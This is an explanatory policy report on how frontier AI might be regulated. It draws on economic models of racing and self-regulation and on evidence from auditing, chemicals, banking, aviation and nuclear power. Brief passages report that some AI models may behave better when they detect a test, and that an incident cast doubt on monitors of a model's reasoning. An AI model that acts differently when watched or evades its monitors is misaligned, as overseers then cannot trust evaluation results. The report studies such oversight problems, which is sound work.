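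When firms can hide their newest models for a fixed time before release, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists had examined trust by supposing that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). When trust is low enough, both race until disaster arrives. Faster news of a rival's decision to stop usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can backfire for a while, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first.

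The 2013 finding that information is dangerous comes from a model in which a team can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In the newer models, a team can also respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own. Developers release AI models every few months and watch one another closely, so their situation is closer to the newer models. But if a company came to believe that the next AI model would decide the race, the 2013 model would fit its situation better.

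### When voluntary restraint can work

None of these racing models includes a public that might demand a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can push for regulation, but only by organising a costly political campaign. Companies can therefore prevent a law by improving their conduct until the campaign is no longer worth the cost to consumers.

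For example, suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10 and a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody will campaign for it. The public gets most of the benefits without paying for a campaign, and the companies avoid a stricter rule. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which this leaves everyone better off. Using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, they also found that American firms cut toxic releases when membership grew.

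In this model, companies behave well because they face a credible threat of legislation. If the campaign costs 9 instead of 4, companies need to offer only a little more than 1. Anything that makes a law harder to pass, including a federal measure that stops states from legislating, would therefore be expected to weaken voluntary promises. Companies' good conduct may not prove that a law is unnecessary, since the threat of one may be the reason for that conduct.

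The public also has to judge correctly what it is giving up. Experiments described in Political Science Now's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggest that it may settle for too little. Voters, activists and government officials became less supportive of strict environmental rules after learning of relatively modest voluntary programmes, especially when every company in the industry had joined. An industry-wide AI pledge might also reduce support for a law, whether or not the pledge required much of companies.

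Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, defended a different kind of voluntary arrangement. Developers in their model race for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but it carries a risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Whether it is worthwhile depends on that risk. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three zones:

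- Below a 33% risk of disaster, the racers as a group do better by going fast, and they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group by being safe, but competition drives them to be unsafe.
- Above 78%, safety is in each racer's own interest.

Only the middle zone needs intervention, but a regulator may not know which zone the industry is in. A regulator that punishes all unsafe development also suppresses racing in the lowest zone, where racing is useful innovation under the model's assumptions.

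The proposed solution is to let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, then punish only those who sign and break it. Rivals or an outside institution can punish violators by slowing them down. Developers that never sign go unpunished, but they don't take over the middle zone because many signatories promise to be safe only with partners that have also signed, and race against everyone else. In the simulations, this produced more safety in the middle zone without discouraging speed in the lowest one.

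Ordinary voluntary commitments carry no such penalty, so the model lends little support to the promises AI companies usually make. When punishment was costly or weak, the simulations also produced cheats who signed the agreement and then ignored it.

The underlying model has a more basic limit. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced it, states that the risk is personal to the unsafe players, so nobody else gets hurt. At a 30% risk, going fast is worth 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05 times as much as being safe, so the model classes it as good for the group. That advantage would disappear if each disaster also harmed outsiders by as little as an eighth of the prize's value. The case against over-regulation therefore suits products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, rather than an AI model that helps someone attack a hospital.

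### The race to the top

Developers have their own theory of how voluntary action could spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it the "Race to the Top". One company adopts a responsible practice and shows it is workable. Talented people then prefer to work there, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

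In the two-developer game, this adds a reward for being careful. If a careful developer gains recruits and customers worth more than 2 compared with a fast one, both will choose to be careful without any fine. This works only if outsiders can see who is careful, enough of them care about it, and the practice costs less than the recruits and customers are worth.

Publishing a safety technique fits that description well because it is inexpensive and visible, and a rival can adopt it within months. Delaying a profitable model is expensive, and outsiders can barely see a company spend longer on internal tests. The mechanism should therefore spread inexpensive, public measures much more readily than expensive or private ones. Even if it improves the average developer's behavior, a single developer that values speed over reputation could still cause a catastrophe.

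Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He now wants legislation as well. His account of how rivals react to recruits is first-hand, but his company benefits if people believe it, and he doesn't say how many practices rivals ignored.

In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms lobby for bad rules and then gain from being "good citizens" under them, because socially minded employees value the chance to correct the resulting harm. Corporate responsibility can then raise or lower society's welfare, depending on how much political influence costs. An AI company would fit this model if it recruited on its safety record while lobbying against a law that would make its rivals match that record, but not if it lobbied for the law.

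### Why the placing of a rule matters

The case for law also has a problem, because a weak rule can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps into a medical product. Both can invest in safety, and they bargain over how to share the revenue.

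With no regulation, the developer in the worked example brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and they split the revenue equally. A regulator then orders only the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly less than it was already achieving. The developer now does less because it knows the specialist must make up any shortfall. It brings safety to only about 0.245, and the specialist raises it to the required 0.49. The developer's share of the revenue rises to 88% and its payoff roughly doubles, while the specialist is left with almost nothing.

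The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, and its size depends on invented numbers. But Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule causes a fall in every game of this type where the two companies share revenue. Regulating only the uses of AI, as IBM's Christina Montgomery suggested to the Senate in 2023, could therefore have the same effect if the rules for those uses are lax.

Minimum standards for both companies worked much better. When the regulator required 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubled. With revenue still split equally, each company's payoff rose from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest that much before, but neither could trust the other to do so until the law required it.

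That result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they can't tell which products are safer, higher standards only add costs, and companies have reason to resist them. The model also leaves open why a particular company asks for regulation. The company may want a binding promise from everyone, as in the model, or a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself.

### What developers know that regulators do not

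The argument for listening to developers is that a regulator without their knowledge may write a useless rule. Suppose a law required every developer to run an automated monitor over its models' reasoning. Anthropic's own study of a Mythos 5 incident had already given it reason to doubt such monitors. A regulator that hadn't heard about the incident could have made a weak safeguard compulsory and believed the problem solved.

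Developers also know what is feasible, including how long a test takes, what it costs and whether the newest models have begun to recognise it as a test. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the economics, treats letting an industry make its own rules as delegating to an agent who knows more than the government does. Delegation saves the government from acquiring the knowledge itself, but the agent may use that knowledge for its own ends.

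The quality of a developer's advice depends on whether anyone can check it. If a developer says that a certain test no longer works, a government institute can run the test and see. If it says that a three-month delay would let China take the lead, nobody can test that, and the developer gains if officials believe it. Advice that would cost the adviser money also deserves more trust than advice that would save it money. A regulator could require test results and incident reports from developers, and hear their objections in public, without giving them a vote on the rules.

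### Why regulators may end up serving the industry

The classic argument for limiting companies' role in regulation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler did not use the phrase in that article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

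An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. Suppose a rule would bring five companies an extra $500 million a year and cost 300 million people $3 each. The public would lose $900 million, but no one will spend a day fighting over $3. Each company has $100 million at stake and can hire full-time staff to argue its side. Officials hear from the companies every week and hardly ever from the public, so even an honest official may come to see the problem as the companies do.

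In theory, an industry may want rules too weak to change anything, or rules strict enough to keep newcomers out. Strict rules can keep newcomers out because fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A requirement that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 50% at one with $10 million. The large company might willingly pay that to get rid of a competitor, and this suspicion is behind David Sacks's charge against Amodei.

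A rule that imposes a fixed cost can still be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the theory by Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, who accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. American banking rules passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe far more easily than small ones can, but few people would conclude that the testing should stop.

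Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what an AI developer can afford. A young developer may have almost no revenue but billions of dollars from investors, so it could easily afford a duty that costs $5 million to meet. Legislators can reduce the burden on companies that really are small by applying the duty only to the most capable models. The exemption has to depend on the model rather than the company's size, because a dangerous model from a small company can do as much harm as one from a large company.

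Stigler's "as a rule" was also too strong. ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. If industries always got the regulation they wanted, they would not need to fight so many rules. Ogus is more pessimistic about industries writing their own rules. He argues that theory, supported by empirical studies, suggests such systems inherently invite rent-seeking, or making money by bending the rules in one's own favour. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to design the companies' role carefully. Excluding them might not prevent capture, since lobbyists can influence an agency that gives them no formal role.

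### Letting companies write rules that the state enforces

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes enforced self-regulation, which is meant to use companies' knowledge without trusting their motives. Each company writes a set of rules for its own operations. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and breaking an approved rule is against the law. The company's own inspectors check compliance, and the agency checks the inspectors' work.

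Applied to AI, this would turn a developer's safety framework, the document describing which dangers it tests for and how it will respond, from a public promise into a legal duty. In the two-developer game, a developer that broke its promise would now risk being caught and fined. Rules could also change as fast as the technology, since a company can propose a new one without waiting for a legislature.

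The weak point is approval, because an agency that knows less than the developer may accept a framework full of loopholes. The agency can partly protect itself by comparing companies. If four developers say they can test for a danger before release and a fifth says this is impossible, the agency has good grounds to reject the fifth's framework. The comparison fails if all five agree on a low standard, and a shared industry body could make such an agreement easier.

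Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* describes a pyramid of measures, with cheap and cooperative ones at the bottom. Regulators should normally start there and move up only when those measures fail. An agency might begin with advice, move on to warnings and fines, and finally withdraw a company's licence. Companies cooperate with the early measures because they know they could eventually lose their licence. However, if a danger could become irreversible within days, a regulator may have to start much higher up the pyramid.

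The remedy for capture is to give public-interest groups a formal role in regulation, an arrangement Ayres and Braithwaite call tripartism. The groups would have access to all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with companies, and be able to go to court if it fails to act. A company would then have to win over the groups as well as the regulator. Braithwaite argues that without some third party, money power will capture and corrupt regulation.

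A critical review, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, objects that the case for tripartism underestimates the many subtle influences of interest groups. A public-interest group has donors, staff who may want jobs in industry, and causes that the wider public may not share. In AI, a group worried about catastrophe and a group worried about discrimination might want very different rules, and someone would have to choose which one got the seat. The case for tripartism therefore depends on groups that are independent of developers and expert enough to follow the discussion. Letting several groups compete for the seat would help with independence but not with expertise.

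### Buying regulation from private firms

Another proposal would give the detailed work of regulation to private regulators instead of the government or the developers. It comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto. Governments would decide what results they want and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these firms, which would compete for its business.

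Under Clark and Hadfield's plan, a government might set a maximum rate at which a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice. One private regulator might meet that target by inspecting training data, and another by testing the chatbot every night. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, private regulators could also require monitoring hardware and collect fines directly. Clark and Hadfield distinguish their plan from self-regulation because the government, rather than the company, would set the outcomes. They hope competition would draw money and talent into regulation and produce better methods than a government office could.

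The worry is that a company will choose the most lenient regulator. Private regulators competing for customers, like developers competing on speed, each gain by being a little less careful than their rivals. Researchers have tested whether this happens with auditors in other industries. Public Knowledge expects private regulators to give companies cover for harmful practices, though it notes the plan's concession that governments would have to supervise these regulators and keep the industry from capturing them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, also says that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

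Licensed private regulators should work best where a government can measure results often and cheaply. If a chatbot answers a million medical questions a day, officials can sample its answers each month and withdraw the licence of any private regulator whose clients miss the target. A lenient regulator would then lose its business. Officials can't measure the rate of engineered pandemics this way, because several years without one could reflect either excellent regulation or luck. For that kind of danger, they would have to judge private regulators by their methods, which would take much of the same expertise that officials had hoped the regulators would supply.

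## What studies of other industries found

A company that can choose its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, and economists have measured how much difference this makes. Their best evidence comes from factories in India. Research on the chemical, banking, aircraft and nuclear power industries covers other arrangements, from a voluntary code with no outside checks to an industry body with its own inspectors.

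### Auditors that factories chose and paid

A 1996 court ruling in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, made highly polluting factories hire an auditor each year to measure what they released into the air and water. The auditor visited three times and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. An auditor could lose its certificate for false reporting, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

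Judging by what they charged, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups at random. One group kept the old system. For the other, the rules changed in four ways over two years:

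- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

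Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest evidence came from dust in boiler chimneys, which was legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit and 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and 19% were in that range.

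Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the experiment changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This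 makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories, so an honest report could seriously harm a factory.

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay mattered. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A central fund would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor who expects no recheck can still take a bribe.

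Forty-two audit firms worked in the area in the first year, and a dust reading meant the same thing regardless of which firm took it. If assessors were assigned to AI developers at random, as some have proposed, there would be far fewer qualified firms to choose from. Two competent assessors can also reach different conclusions about the same model, as AISI and Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra.

### Sending more inspectors

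Alongside the audit trial, the same four economists tested the simpler idea of sending more government inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors used their own judgement, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Using a model, the economists estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about who was polluting. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

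Random assignment helped in the auditing trial because factories could no longer pick their own auditors, but random visits hurt in the inspection trial because they kept inspectors from using what they knew. An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer because there are so few, but it would still have to decide which models and dangers to examine most closely. The inspection trial is a reason to leave that decision to the regulator's judgement.

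### A voluntary code for chemical companies

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside auditors. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in the decade to 1990. In 1989 its trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with local communities.

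The codes listed activities without requiring any particular result. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, the chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

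King and Lenox compared members with non-members using a federal inventory of toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but this stricter method had little data because it depends on the few companies that joined or left. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that had nothing to do with the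 programme.

If dirty companies join because they need the good publicity, the programme's effect is hard to separate from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They relied partly on the fact that a company joins as a whole. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so comparing it with similar non-member plants shows more clearly what membership does.

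Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset about four years of that decline. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per worker, found no average reduction and, in several versions, a 7–9% increase in air pollution. The size of the increase evidently depends on the method, but none of this research found that the average member polluted less because of membership.

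King and Lenox had suggested why a code might even make things worse. Without one, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once every member displays the same badge, the badge works as a "smoke screen" that lets poor performers make less effort.

### Fewer accidents, more pollution

The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. By its main estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66.

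The larger figure needs caution, because the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, about 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1, so the benefit appears only after adjusting for the fact that riskier plants joined. In the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. The model also implies that without the programme, 4.3% of member plants would have had an accident of any kind in a given year, while 6.7% would have had one of the narrower types that the codes address. These two figures cannot both be right, because the first should include every plant counted in the second.

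Even so, the programme could well have made plants safer without making them cleaner. An accident in this industry destroys about $26 million of the company's own property on average, and it can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Preventing one may take little more than getting senior managers to pay attention, and workers have good reason to help. Responsible Care was well suited to getting that attention, because chief executives had to sign their companies' annual reports, and executives from leading companies put pressure on laggards at quarterly meetings. But cutting toxic releases often requires expensive new equipment, and a company might gain nothing by cutting releases of chemicals that the law did not restrict.

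The same division is likely in AI. A developer loses a lot if thieves copy its best model or its chatbot alarms paying customers, so an industry code could help by spreading good practice on both. The developer loses much less when a criminal uses its model to rob somebody else, and the chemical evidence gives little reason to expect a voluntary code to do much about that kind of misuse.

Responsible Care later changed. By 2002, the industry was telling its critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In 2005, it made independent certification mandatory for every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's warning therefore applies to the earlier version and to programmes modelled on it.

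Researchers could show that version was weak only because federal law made plants report their toxic releases. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. This is true of AI, because no public inventory records the harm that each developer's models do.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks fund their loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Before 2007, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. A new international agreement, Basel II, then let banks estimate each borrower's risk with models they designed themselves. Riskier borrowers required more capital.

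This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because a public authority had to approve what each company had written. To get a model approved by German supervisors, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, it had to check the model against actual results every year. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of settings between them, and supervisors had to monitor them all.

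Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the outcome in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), using the German central bank's records of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample used their own models, but those banks made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models gradually, so a company might have loans from two of these banks in the same year when only one bank's model had been approved. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the estimate from the approved model affected a bank's capital requirement. The two estimates should have been about the same. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22–29% lower when they counted towards the requirement, which reduced the capital needed by 12.5–17.5%.

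The banks seem to have known that their models understated the risk. They charged similar or higher interest on the loans that the models rated as safer, and losses on those loans were also similar or higher. The models understated risk more at banks that were short of capital and for borrowers where a small change in the estimate reduced the capital requirement the most. If the rules had used actual default rates, the capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

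All of this could happen without anyone falsifying a number. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a model was approved, and the problem was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The change also favoured the biggest banks. Banks with their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that could not afford such systems.

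A developer's safety framework has the same weakness if the developer designs the tests that determine which precautions it must take. A safety team could be honest about every result and still drift towards tests that its models pass. Banks were easier to supervise than AI developers would be, because borrowers default every year and an outsider with the right records can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The next Basel agreement limited how far a bank's models could reduce its capital requirement. A rule for AI could similarly set minimum precautions that apply whatever a developer's own tests find.

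### Boeing employees who checked for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the agency. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

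In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In its September 2020 report, the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and poor oversight by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

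An investigation of a single failure has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence about delegation in general than the Gujarat trial is about auditors. The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the certification system was effective. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law that December, but it set penalties for managers who interfered with the employees doing the delegated work and required the FAA to approve each of those employees.

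People at Boeing understood the danger, but what they knew stayed inside the company. An AI developer's staff will usually be the first to notice that a model is behaving badly, so it matters a great deal whether they must tell a regulator and whether a manager can punish them for doing so. The MAX also went wrong even though the aviation industry had spent decades building up detailed standards for how rare a dangerous failure must be. AI developers and regulators don't yet have standards that exact.

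### Nuclear power and the conditions for success

The most favourable case is American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit and grade plants, and the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of INPO's first years, takes its title from the companies' position after the accident, when another one at any plant could have threatened the whole industry.

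Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and King and Lenox drew on his work to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

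The evidence for INPO is less exact than the evidence against early Responsible Care. Rees studied one industry closely but had no similar reactors outside the programme for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

A shared reputation cannot explain INPO's success by itself, because chemical companies had one too. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a chemical accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis had hit the industry, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Worryingly, the programme seems to have protected its members' reputations even though they did not pollute less. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the problem.

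King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and have clear and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. The more effective ones also provide a forum for negotiating new rules as circumstances change. The early Responsible Care programme had many meetings and some outside pressure but no impartial checks. Proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator would include such checks from the start.

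Regulators also affect whether companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through, which weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst companies.

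Short and Toffel's findings qualify the theory that companies behave well to avoid a law. The threat of a law may be enough to get a company to make a promise, but routine inspection seems to do more to make the company keep it. An AI company that signs a pledge to head off legislation may therefore be less likely to keep it if nobody checks afterwards.

### How closely AI resembles these industries

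The value of these precedents for AI depends on how many companies are involved, whether outsiders can measure the harm, how fast the technology changes and how settled the standards are.

| Industry | Companies | How outsiders can measure harm | Pace of change | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | Hundreds | Repeat the pollution reading | Slow | A legal limit for each pollutant |
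| American chemicals, 1990s | About 1,500 | Consult public records of toxic releases | Slow | Required practices but no required results |
| German banks with their own models | 45 | Compare forecasts with defaults | Years to approve a bank's models | Detailed formulas |
| Large passenger aircraft | Two main makers | Test the design and investigate crashes | Years for a new design | Detailed rules built up over decades |
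| American nuclear power | Dozens | Inspect plants and study incidents | Slow | Detailed rules, stricter after 1979 |
| Frontier AI | A small group | Repeat some tests, such as those for hacking | Months between models | Still unsettled |

Frontier AI has few enough developers for each to know roughly what the others are doing, which should make it easier for them to pressure each other, as it did in nuclear power. But AI developers compete fiercely, and a disaster at one may not threaten the rest as it did among reactor owners. The American government could have closed every reactor in the country after another meltdown, but it could not recall open-weight models, and some developers are beyond the reach of American law. A developer might expect to survive a rival's disaster, or even to gain customers from it.

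The Gujarat method should transfer best to hacking tests, because a second laboratory can repeat them. Rechecking a fifth of an assessor's results would cost little once somebody had built the simulated network. The Indian auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls for the day. The engineering colleges that rechecked the auditors' results came unannounced. An AI model may likewise behave better when it detects signs of a test, as some newer Claude models may have done. An unannounced visit to the developer would not prevent that, so the recheck would have to look like ordinary work to the model.

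Speed is a more serious obstacle. German supervisors wanted three years of experience with a risk model before they would approve it, and the chemical industry took 16 years to make outside certification mandatory. A frontier AI model can be out of date within months, so approval on the German timetable would come long after developers had replaced the model. INPO's approach is more promising because its inspectors judge how a company runs its plants. Inspectors could similarly judge how a developer tests and secures its models, and much of what they learned would still apply to the next model.

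The standards will be the hardest part to copy. An auditor in Ahmedabad could compare an honest reading of a factory's dust with the limit of 150, but an assessor of a frontier model may have no agreed number to compare an honest reading with. Paying assessors from a common fund would remove one motive to favor the developer. The accuracy bonus that seems to have helped in Gujarat would be harder to reproduce, because someone has to know the correct result to decide whether an assessor has earned the bonus.

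## Whether AI companies kept their published promises

Because there is no agreed standard for a safe frontier model, outsiders have mostly judged AI companies by the companies' own promises. The first big set came in July 2023, two months after the Senate hearing, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

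The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is three pages long and sets no penalties or deadlines. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one, so they did not cover models already on sale.

### Scoring the White House commitments

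In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

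Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users tell whether audio or images came from AI | 92% |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
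| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts | 35% |
| Use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already closer to the July signatories' ordinary business. Inflection's score supports that explanation, because it signed in July but scored only 37%, while the other six July signatories took the top six places.

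Those six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Part of that lead comes from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues gave members two of the 30 points, accepting membership as evidence of sharing information about risks.

### From a promise to a score

Whether a company kept its promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws depends heavily on how the scorer interprets that promise. Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay people who find security weaknesses. The signatories promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for their new AI models, or to include AI in their existing bounties.

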